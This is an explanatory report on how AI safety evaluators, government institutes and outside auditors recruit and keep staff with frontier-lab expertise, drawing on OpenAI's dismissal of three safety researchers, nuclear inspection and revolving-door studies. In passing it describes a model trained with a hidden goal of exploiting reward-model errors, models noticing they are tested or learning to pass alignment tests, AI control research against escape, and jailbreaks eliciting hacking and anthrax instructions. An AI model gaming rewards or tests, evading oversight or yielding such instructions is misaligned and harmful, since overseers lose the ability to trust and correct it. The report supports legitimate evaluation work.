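| Mikita Balesni | Apollo Research, an independent evaluator | testing alignment; agreements between companies on monitoring | he believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests |

Korbak said that "talking to METR was my job". The letter adds that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation while it was under way, and that he tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni's work also required a lot of contact with outsiders. According to the letter, he checked with his managers and took care to remove sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had been given access to the executive's email for recruiting, and had asked IT to remove it when she no longer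 needed it. The letter says that IT failed to do so, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

According to a later EconoTimes report, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI had not approved Signal for this, but said that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

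OpenAI has not said publicly what information it believes the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair. The two accounts may be compatible, since Korbak could have had the job of talking to METR and still have told it something OpenAI wanted kept private. Disappearing messages make such questions harder to settle, both for the company and for staff who want to prove they did nothing wrong.

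The researchers also brought know-how into OpenAI. Balesni helped found Apollo Research in 2023 and, according to the letter, was one of the first people to notice that models were becoming aware of being tested. In Balesni, OpenAI hired someone who had developed evaluation skills outside the frontier labs. Wang interned at OpenAI in 2019 and returned from UK AISI in 2025. Before joining the company, the three had also started a paper on monitoring models' reasoning with researchers from across the industry.

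### If staff stop talking to outsiders

An OpenAI engineer who noticed that METR had misread one of the company's logs might once have sent a quick message to explain. After the dismissals, the engineer may ask a lawyer first, or decide that the mistake is METR's to fix. METR might then never learn of the mistake, even though OpenAI would not have refused any request.

An evaluator in that position depends more on hiring. A recruit from OpenAI might spot the misreading at once, and OpenAI could not end that help by withdrawing METR's access. But a recruit's detailed knowledge goes out of date as the lab changes its tools, and someone from Anthropic may know little about OpenAI's logs. METR would need to keep hiring from every lab it examines, out of a workforce of perhaps a few hundred. Each hire would leave a lab with one fewer safety researcher to answer questions, and METR would have more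 staff assessing their former colleagues.

Labs would lose too, because a company whose staff are afraid to explain its systems will get less useful criticism of them. In a three-week trial that ended on 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, found weaknesses in a version of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed the weaknesses that affected the system in use, though METR did not check this.

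The dismissed researchers who wrote the letter feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or restrict its work with outside assessors. OpenAI has not ended that work so far, and in November it named four groups that would assess the company on site. Assessors working on site may learn more from staff than METR could through informal messages, provided employees feel free to volunteer information they haven't been asked for.

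Stricter rules need not discourage employees from helping outside safety organisations. Korbak, Wang and Balesni themselves asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with such organisations. An engineer who knows which subjects they may discuss, and which app to use, can correct a mistake by METR without risking their job.

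## The British and American government institutes

METR can study a lab from the inside only while the lab allows it. A government can put more pressure on a company, but in mid-2023 hardly any government employed people who could test a frontier model. Britain and the United States each founded an institute that year to test such models, and in 2024 each institute gave a senior post to a researcher who had helped develop RLHF at OpenAI. The British institute, UK AISI, now has more than 100 technical staff. The American one, CAISI, is much smaller and has no permanent director.

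### Building a British team from one researcher

The technology investor Ian Hogarth became chair of what became UK AISI in June 2023. The government department that houses it then had about 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April. Eleven weeks after Hogarth started, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), as the institute was then called, claimed that its researchers had more than 50 years of combined frontier experience. Some had worked at DeepMind or Microsoft, others at non-profits or a university research centre.

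Hogarth (2023), in *Frontier AI Taskforce*, reported that the research team had tripled by October. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, counted 23 technical researchers in February and hoped for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) reported over 30 in May.

| Date | Technical researchers | Combined frontier experience claimed |
|---|---|---|
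| June 2023 | 1 | 3 years |
| September 2023 | not given | over 50 years |
| October 2023 | not given | 150 years |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 years |
| May 2024 | over 30 | not given |
| 2026 | over 100 | not given |

Hogarth called the total in the last column the institute's "core KPI", meaning its main measure of performance, but it is a poor measure of know-how. If the 168 years belonged to those 23 researchers, they averaged about seven years each, so a typical one had started in early 2017, before Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Much of the total was probably academic research or work on far smaller models.

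The measure also leaves out what colleagues learn from each other. If a former DeepMind researcher taught ten colleagues to spot a flawed test and then left, the total would fall even though the institute would be better at testing than before the researcher came.

### Who came, and on what terms

Two of the senior recruits came from frontier labs. Jade Leung joined from OpenAI in October 2023 and was chief technology officer by May 2024. She had led OpenAI's governance team, so she probably knew more about how a lab makes decisions about risk than about how to train a model. Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind in December 2023, started as a research director in April 2024 and later became chief scientist. When Hogarth and Rajkumar were first hiring, a candidate had doubted that they would ever recruit someone like Irving. When Hogarth announced the appointment, he invited researchers who wanted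 to work with Irving to apply.

Other leaders came from universities and the intelligence services. Yarin Gal joined from Oxford and kept his post there. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who had worked with DeepMind since it was a small start-up, took charge of research on AI's effects on society. Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director in 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

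Staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, which is high for a British government job. But The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that many of them gave up packages worth millions at AI companies. Some describe their time at the institute as a "tour of duty". Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, also sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion in early 2023 and nearly $900 billion by May 2026.

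The AI Security Institute's hiring rules are looser than is usual in government. It can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles, though non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality requirements. Technical candidates typically have a technical interview and a take-home coding test, which assess know-how directly, as METR's work trials do. Interviewers don't require the rigid answer formats that civil service candidates often rehearse.

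The institute has also used secondments. In 2023 the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, joined on loan to help design tests of AI's social effects. Britain later agreed to create secondment routes with Canada's institute, and in 2025 the British and American governments committed to "exchanging talent" between their institutes. None of these arrangements involved a frontier lab. A researcher on loan from OpenAI would have up-to-date know-how but would be testing their own employer's products.

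Partnerships also let the institute use lab experience without hiring anyone. Heidy Khlaaf had led the safety evaluation of the programming model Codex at OpenAI. By 2023 she was at the security firm Trail of Bits, where she led its work with the Taskforce. ARC Evals, the team that became METR, also helped to assess risks before the government's AI summit that November.

### What the lab alumni added

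The leadership of Inspect, the institute's free software for running evaluations, came largely from outside the labs. J. J. Allaire led its development, and his earlier projects included RStudio and Quarto, popular open-source tools for data analysis and technical publishing. In *Case Study*, Allaire (2024) credits contributors from other organisations with helping the platform evolve quickly. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute also released parts of the other software behind its evaluations and an engineering playbook. A new institution can now start from these tools, which did not exist when Hogarth arrived.

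By 5 February 2024, two months before Irving started, the institute had begun testing models before their release. Leung and several former DeepMind staff may have helped, but the institute also needed access to the models. Nine companies had agreed at the November summit to let governments test new models before release. Without that agreement, the recruits' experience would have been of little use for this work.

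Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, is a 25-year-old American who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after attending Harvard. In the spring of 2026, his team got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips after about six hours. It used thousands of automated questions to get another chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. Davies's career suggests that a good researcher can learn to do and lead this work without first spending years at a frontier lab.

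Security specialists matter more in other tests. In one exercise, a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Designing the exercise requires someone who knows how real networks fail. The institute usually looks for experience with language models, but it tells applicants that some of its most valuable hires will be experts in fields such as cybersecurity.

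The institute's alignment research is the strongest evidence for the value of lab alumni. Irving gives his own account of it in *Reflections on AISI* (2026). Soon after he joined, the institute set up a team on safety cases, which it later split into several teams. Irving may have brought about this change, or the institute may have hired him for a plan it already had, since Hogarth announced a move into basic safety research in the same report that announced Irving's appointment.

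One of these research areas was AI control, which looks for ways to limit the harm a model could do even if it tried to escape oversight. When the institute began, no developer had such defences in place for its researchers to copy, so they invented some and had one team defend while another attacked. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitors of this kind.

Irving's colleagues had plenty of opportunity to learn from him. At first he spent about 80% of his technical advising on safety cases, but by the end he spent 20% on one speciality, alignment, and the rest helping most of the institute's research teams. In 2026 he announced that he would leave for family reasons, return to California and start a non-profit for alignment research, while continuing to advise the institute. If the institute's alignment work stays at the same standard, that will be good evidence that his colleagues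 learned what he knew.

When Irving left DeepMind, he believed that most of the technical safety research he cared about belonged inside a company, and that he was giving it up to advise on policy. He now thinks he was wrong and blames his "AI lab blinders". Some research does need full access to the newest models or very large training runs, but he thinks lab researchers easily come to see this part as the important part. He also thinks habit and groupthink keep the companies' safety work within a fairly narrow range. A new institution that hires only from the labs could end up doing the same narrow range of research with less computing power.

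It would also have to keep its knowledge of the labs up to date. According to The New York Times, the companies do not tell the institute's researchers how they train their top models. The AI Security Institute says that its collaborations give it "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if companies describe their general approach but withhold the details. Former lab staff can guess some of the missing details, but their knowledge can go out of date. Irving, for example, left DeepMind nine months before OpenAI released o1.

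### Departures from the British side

There seems to be no published count of how many people have left UK AISI for the labs. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, led a team at the institute before joining the company. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who helped set up the Taskforce, returned to academic work and advocacy after six months rather than joining a lab.

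The most controversial departure was Matt Clifford's. Clifford, an entrepreneur, had helped build the Taskforce and organise the 2023 summit. In September 2026 he became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs. He planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public research funder that holds a commercial licence with Anthropic, and a government department had approved safeguards for the arrangement. Senior MPs objected, and he announced his resignation from ARIA five days after starting the new job, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Nobody has alleged that he did anything improper.

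Clifford, who did not go to Anthropic as a safety researcher, knows well how British ministers and officials make decisions about AI. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, argued that such knowledge can weaken the government's position if it later wants to restrain the company. A tester who leaves for a lab would pose a different risk, because knowing how the institute tests models could help the lab prepare for the tests. The civil service's business appointment rules, which cover institute staff, let the government set conditions on jobs that officials take after they leave.

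### Christiano and the American centre

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In March 2024 two anonymous sources told VentureBeat that NIST staff had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI. The staff feared for the institute's objectivity because of his links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and pays particular attention to the risk of an AI catastrophe. They do not seem to have objected to his past work at OpenAI.

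Divyansh Kaushik, then at the Federation of American Scientists, thought Christiano "extremely qualified" for the institute's work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but sympathised with measurement scientists who had to evaluate hypothetical dangers. The Commerce Department went ahead with the appointment, and NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named Christiano head of AI safety on 16 April 2024. ExecutiveGov (2024) reported that his job included overseeing evaluations of models for national security risks. He had been on the British Taskforce's advisory board since September 2023.

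The American institute was new, so most of its staff were still on probation and especially exposed when the Trump administration planned layoffs at NIST in February 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The institute survived under a new name, CAISI, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models (Fortune, 2026). Christiano was still head of AI safety that summer, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described the centre as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

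### Burns, Fall and the White House

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had moved from OpenAI's Superalignment team to Anthropic, to direct the centre. He lost the post after four days. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House had him removed once it realised he had worked for Anthropic. The company had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the administration had declared it a risk to the military's supply chain.

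In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) reports that the Commerce Department said it had decided to go in another direction and thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. This account differs from the Post's but does not contradict it, because the department never said why it had changed its mind. Sources told Mitchell that Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when the department picked Chris Fall instead. In August, Congressman Ro Khanna (2026) asked the department to justify its decision and wrote that many people believed the reason was hostility to Burns's former employer.

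Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. In November, NIST head Arvind Raman was still doing the job as acting director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

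In June the administration also stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, Transformer reported. In July, however, the British and American institutes released a joint preliminary test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

In October the White House planned to bring three of the centre's senior officials under its own technology and cybersecurity chiefs. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The following month two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry, while supporters hope the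 centre will gain influence and money.

The American centre had apparently tested one of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the administration imposed export controls on them, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision. The centre's testers seem to have had much the same trouble influencing their government as OpenAI's Superalignment team had inside the company, where it lost arguments about computing power despite its expertise.

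### Similar expertise, very different institutes

| | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | £66 million (about $88 million) | $10 million, or about $15 million in 2026 with a loan |
| Staff in mid-2026 | over 100 technical staff | less than a third of the British total |
| Senior lab alumni | Leung, Irving | Christiano |
| Leadership in 2026 | one interim director | two directors, then an acting one |
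| Publishing | continues, though much stays private | mostly stopped in June 2026 |
| Power to compel companies | none | none |

The Associated Press puts the British budget at about eight times the American one, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. The loan explains most of the difference.

Irving and Christiano had similar backgrounds, and both had co-written OpenAI's 2019 paper on RLHF. However, Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none discovered by the American one. This suggests that hiring people with that experience is not enough to make an institute effective. The comparison is rough, because companies choose what to include in these reports and the American centre may pass on sensitive findings in secret.

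Money is an obvious explanation, since it pays for a larger team, which can test more models in more ways. Britain also had more freedom over whom it hired. Most permanent jobs in the American federal government are open only to citizens, whereas the British institute could put an American in charge of attacking safeguards. British ministers also trusted their institute enough to make Leung the prime minister's AI adviser while she remained its chief technology officer. She is as close to political power as the American officials who now answer to the White House, but nobody appears to have stopped her institute from publishing.

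Two cases are too few to tell which of these differences mattered most. The differences may also be linked, because a government that trusts an institute will usually give it more money, and good results then earn it more trust. Irving noticed something like this in Britain, where successful work won the institute more freedom to operate in its own way. The two institutes also share research and sometimes test models together, so American know-how may have contributed to some of the British results.

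A better comparison would include more countries, such as Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore, which have similar institutes. If several of these institutes tested the same model separately, researchers could check whether those with more former lab employees found more faults, after accounting for differences in budget and access.

### Loyalty and grudges

People who distrust lab alumni in government usually worry that they will go easy on their former employers. An alumnus may own shares, have friends at the company or hope to return. Hogarth's sale of his Anthropic stake addressed only the first concern. Selling shares also costs the most for early employees of successful companies, who are often the most experienced.

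Former employees may also judge their old company too harshly. Jan Leike left OpenAI after a long disagreement with its leaders, and Joe Benton left Anthropic because he thought outsiders needed to hold AI companies to account. An institute that hired either of them to test his old company's models would gain a well-informed critic, but the company would have some reason to question the results.

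If the Post's report is right, the objection to Burns had little to do with any personal bias. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and only the Anthropic job seems to have caused trouble. Christiano, who had also worked at OpenAI, kept his post. A government in a dispute with one company may treat that company's former staff as its allies, even if they left because they disagreed with it. An institution that depends on such a government may have to pass over the best-qualified candidate, or choose someone whose former employer is in favour, though that favour may not last.

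UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including ones from Google and Anthropic, and has broken OpenAI's safeguards. So its staff who came from these companies have not spared their former employers. They could still have treated them slightly more gently or harshly than other labs, and published results would not reveal it, because one lab's models may really be safer than another's. Economists have measured such bias among financial regulators and patent examiners, but nobody seems to have done so for AI testers.

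The usual remedy is to keep alumni away from their former employer's models. This hurts a small team, because the people excluded from testing OpenAI's models would be those who know most about how OpenAI works. The institute could instead let alumni suggest what to look for, and have colleagues with no ties to the company run the tests and judge the results. Those colleagues would also learn from the alumni.

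## Staffing the new outside auditors

Demand for people who can test frontier models is about to spread well beyond METR and the government institutes. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord promising to work with outside auditors or evaluators. On 3 December they agreed on dates, and each company will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

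*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could therefore meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract with a firm that has not yet found anyone qualified. Each company must also form an internal safety team by the same date, and any company without one will be recruiting much the same people as the auditors.

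### How much expertise an audit needs

Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) explains that these audits will measure a company against its own promises. Suppose a lab has promised to test every new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks. An ordinary compliance auditor can confirm from dated records that the tests took place, but somebody with experience of testing models has to judge whether the tests would have detected that ability.

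Stricter proposals depend on that second kind of auditor. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would have auditors decide whether the largest developers' safety practices are good enough. The bill is unlikely to pass before the next Congress. A Massachusetts bill would require yearly compliance audits and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks roughly every four months.

METR's autumn study of Anthropic gives a rough idea of the work involved. It took about 27 weeks of one person's time, mostly to answer a single question about how fast the company was improving its models. Three evaluations a year at each of six companies, at the same effort, would take about 490 weeks, or 11 full-time people. Evaluations that also covered cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control might need 50. Such a rich industry can afford that many, but the field has perhaps a few hundred experienced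 people, most of whom work for the companies. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the skills required, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one."

The auditors will also have to invent some of their methods. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that talk of auditing has got ahead of the science and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A lab can report good scores on an alignment test, but training may only have taught the model to do well on that test. Auditors who have only learned a checklist will soon be out of date because, as Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

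### The organisations that might do it

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) designs standards for audits and does not plan to audit companies itself. Miles Brundage founded it after leaving OpenAI, where he had advised on the company's readiness for AGI until October 2024. Fortune reported in January 2026 that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff for two years. The target works out to about $460,000 per person per year, including overheads.

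METR has much more money, having raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier labs, though it makes heavy use of free access to the companies' models.

The consulting firm Accenture plans to spend even more. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic, and Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Faculty had more than 400 staff when Accenture agreed to buy it in January 2026, but its main business was building AI systems for customers. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks, and is talking to Hugging Face.

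Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing safety groups are too close to the labs. One alternative is to use firms that already assess technology for clients, such as the defence contractor Booz Allen. These firms have people who know how to collect evidence and write an audit report, but few who have worked on a frontier model. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations look only at performance and don't measure, for example, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities.

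Companies choosing between these bodies have little information to guide them. METR staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), but there seems to be no accepted test of whether an evaluator is competent. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) asks of the accord who audits the auditors. The question is fair, although Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would profit from stricter requirements.

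### Four ways to get the know-how

Nobody has measured the main ways of staffing an audit body against each other, so the entries below are rough judgements.

| | Cost | Speed | Independence | Risk of losing the know-how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire lab alumni | high, because labs pay so well | months, or longer with a non-compete or long notice period | possible loyalty or grudge towards the old employer | high if they stay only a year or two |
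| Borrow staff by secondment | low if the lender keeps paying them | weeks or months | weak if the lender is a lab | certain when the loan ends, unless colleagues have learned |
| Train newcomers | lower pay, but a lot of experts' time | a year or more | strong at first | moderate, since labs may recruit them |
| Place auditors inside labs | modest, if the lab cooperates | weeks to learn how one lab works | may weaken as auditors get to know their hosts | the lab can end access, but general skills remain |

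Hiring former lab employees is the quickest way for an auditor to get somebody who has already seen tests go wrong inside a company, but it also invites attacks on the auditor's independence. Critics have raised this concern about METR's recruit from Anthropic and about one of the lead outside investigators of the July break-in at Hugging Face, who is married to Paul Christiano. Christiano has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, though METR told Curi that he joined only after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and that people from the labs are well suited to evaluating models.

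Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and not depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic is paying Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture as a whole could easily afford to lose Anthropic's business, but the people at Faculty whose jobs depend on the contract may be more reluctant to lose it.

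Newcomers avoid most of these conflicts, and METR has hired some straight from PhD programmes. But Irwin warns that training them may take longer than many people realise. In response to the shortage, two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, have drafted a bill with a transition period in which the government would do some of the auditing while private auditors build up their staff. The American government institute would need to grow a great deal to take on that work.

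Unlike the other routes, placing auditors inside a lab mainly helps people who already know something about testing. An outsider with no experience could spend months at Anthropic without knowing which figures to ask for.

### Borrowed inspectors in the nuclear industry

American nuclear plants have lent each other inspectors for more than four decades. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran the country's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, an INPO team spends roughly two weeks at each plant, watching operators work, reading records and interviewing staff. INPO has permanent inspectors, but its teams also include experienced people on loan from other plants. A visiting shift supervisor knows how a control room should run today, and takes any good ideas from the visit back to their own plant.

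The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), gave INPO much of the credit for making the plants safer. American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, while emergency shutdowns became much rarer. Tighter rules from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) after 1979 also helped, as did the later deregulation of electricity markets, which gave owners a stronger reason to keep reactors running.

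Rees also describes a failure at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which INPO criticised for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators slept on duty. A harsh letter from INPO's president helped to push out the company's top executives, but only after the shutdown. INPO's inspectors had the know-how to see the problem, but the company ignored them until a regulator used its power to close the plant.

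AI companies would find it harder than nuclear plants did to lend each other staff. A nuclear plant in Georgia did not compete for customers with one in Illinois, and an accident at either could have turned the public against both. An OpenAI engineer on loan to Anthropic's auditor would see a direct rival's plans and then go back to work at OpenAI. Elon Musk suggested in September 2026 that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, but Curi says some people consider this unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely. An auditor could more safely borrow staff from UK AISI, a university or a security firm. They would know less about the inside of a lab but might know more about attacking models.

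### Resident inspectors

The NRC also stations at least two inspectors at every site with a working reactor. These resident inspectors have offices there and can go almost anywhere without asking permission. The NRC has usually limited their stay at one site to seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. Each new inspector then has to learn the plant from the beginning.

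Sizov (2026) reported for InternetUA that Anthropic prefers to compare its embedded evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. The company encourages staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues. It has given up the right to veto METR's publications and can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. But METR's access still depends on Anthropic's consent, while a bank or a nuclear plant cannot remove its inspectors.

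Even inspectors with permanent access can miss a serious problem. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining about a centimetre thick held back the cooling water. The NRC found that its staff had known about acid deposits at the plant without realising how much damage they could do. An auditor in a lab's offices could similarly read a log of a model's strange behaviour and not recognise it as a warning.

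### Whether the next job makes an examiner lenient

Labs would also like to hire auditors who have lab experience. Economists call the movement of staff between a regulator or auditor and the firms it examines a revolving door, and several have studied whether the prospect of a better-paid job makes examiners treat those firms leniently.

Credit-rating agencies are in a position close to Accenture's, because companies that borrow money usually pay for their own ratings. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied analysts who left an agency to work for a company they had rated. It compared each analyst's ratings of that company with other agencies' ratings of it at the same time, before and after the period in which the analyst might have been seeking a job. Just before the move, the analyst's ratings of the future employer rose by a fraction of one grade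 relative to the other agencies' ratings. The same analysts did not inflate their ratings of other companies.

Patent examiners show a similar pattern. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that American examiners who left for law firms that file patent applications had granted roughly 13% to 18% more patents to the firms that later hired them. An examiner who normally approved 60 of every 100 applications would approve about 68 to 71 from a future employer. Examiners were also more lenient towards firms that might have hired them but didn't, such as those near their old universities. A rule that takes auditors off a case once they accept a job offer would therefore come too late, and would miss the companies that never make an offer.

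But the prospect of a new job can make examiners stricter. DeHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal (2015) traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, who had worked on 284 civil cases over misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had generally won tougher outcomes, such as larger damages relative to investors' losses. They may have wanted to show future employers how good they were. However, the study found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

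Elisabeth Kempf's *The Job Rating Game* (2020) found both effects among analysts at the rating agency Moody's. Investment banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts, which gave analysts a reason to work carefully. Those who left for a bank had been more accurate than colleagues rating similar securities, except when they rated securities sold by the bank that later hired them.

The difference may arise because outsiders can eventually see whether a rating was accurate or a lawyer won a case, while hardly anyone checks whether an examiner should have refused a particular patent. If so, publishing detailed evidence gives an auditor's staff a reason to be strict, because other researchers can spot a weak audit and labs can spot a talented tester. Heavy redactions weaken this incentive. Anthropic lets METR say whether it considers a redaction justified, which helps, but readers still can't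 check the redacted evidence.

Labs may not reward strictness the way law firms do. A law firm wants someone who knows how to win against the SEC, but a lab might prefer an auditor who is easy to work with. No study has yet followed AI auditors into their next jobs.

### An illustration: six posts for lab alumni

Suppose an audit body keeps six posts for people who come straight from labs. The number of posts filled is the number of hires per year multiplied by the average stay in years:

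posts filled = hires per year × length of stay.

If everyone stays for exactly two years, the body needs three hires a year to keep its six posts filled. If arrivals are evenly spread, staff will have been in post for between zero and two years, so on average they left a lab a year ago. If they stay for four years instead, the body needs only three hires every two years, but on average its staff left a lab two years ago.

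How much this matters depends on how quickly the know-how goes out of date. The last two rows of the table show the average share of value remaining across the six, for know-how that loses half its value every six months and for judgement that loses half its value every ten years.

| | Two-year stays | Four-year stays |
|---|---|---|
| Hires per year | 3 | 1.5 |
| Average time since leaving a lab | 1 year | 2 years |
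| Know-how that halves every 6 months | 34% | 18% |
| Know-how that halves every 10 years | 93% | 87% |

When auditors stay twice as long, the auditing body loses nearly half of its short-lived knowledge but very little judgement. Auditors embedded in labs could replace some of that knowledge, since they see the current models and tools. A body with good access to labs should therefore prefer longer stays, and one without it may have to keep recruiting.

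Longer stays also make conflicts of interest easier to manage. Suppose the body keeps recruits away from their old lab's models for their first year. At any given time, three of the six can't work on the lab they know best if stays last two years, compared with one or two if stays last four. However, late in a four-year stay, recruits' knowledge of their old lab is older.

Hiring could be difficult. If each of the six companies had a separate auditor with six such posts and two-year stays, the auditors would need 18 recruits a year in total. Mentat's rough count found about 373 safety staff at four labs, so the equivalent of about 5% of them would have to leave every year for work that probably pays less.

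### Pairing recruits with permanent staff

The calculation counts know-how as lost when the person who has it leaves. This is reasonable, because Singh and Agrawal found that much of a firm's extra use of its recruits' ideas came from the recruits themselves, even years after they joined. An audit body could reduce the loss by pairing each recruit with a permanent employee who works on the same audits.

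On the first audit, the recruit might decide which tests to run and explain why a result looks suspicious. On the second, the permanent employee would do this work while the recruit checked for mistakes. By the time the recruit left, the employee would have led at least one audit and could teach the next recruit how the auditing body works. The two should arrive at different times, so that they don't both leave at once.

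Pairing six recruits with six permanent employees would cost about $5.6 million a year at AVERI's planned spending per head, and more if the recruits earned close to a lab salary. METR's recent fundraising could cover that for years. The recruits' time is scarcer than money, and they would complete fewer tests if they also had to explain them to colleagues.

Confidentiality rules like METR's may also be an obstacle, so an auditor would have to negotiate access for both members of a pair from the start. The permanent employee might also leave, since two years of auditing labs alongside an expert would make them attractive to the labs. An audit body that pays high salaries only to lab alumni could end up training staff for the companies it audits.

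An audit body can check whether pairing has worked by giving staff a model with a known fault. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did something like this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model with a hidden goal of exploiting errors in the reward model that scored its answers, then asked four teams who didn't know the goal to find out what was wrong. Three teams succeeded. The fourth could chat with the model but couldn't inspect its internal workings or training data, so its failure is weak evidence of a lack of skill.

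Real audits rarely give such a clear answer. An audit body could build similar exercises with small open models, without needing a lab's permission, and give them to its permanent staff while the recruits are still there. If the permanent staff miss a fault that the recruits find, the body still has time to train the permanent staff.
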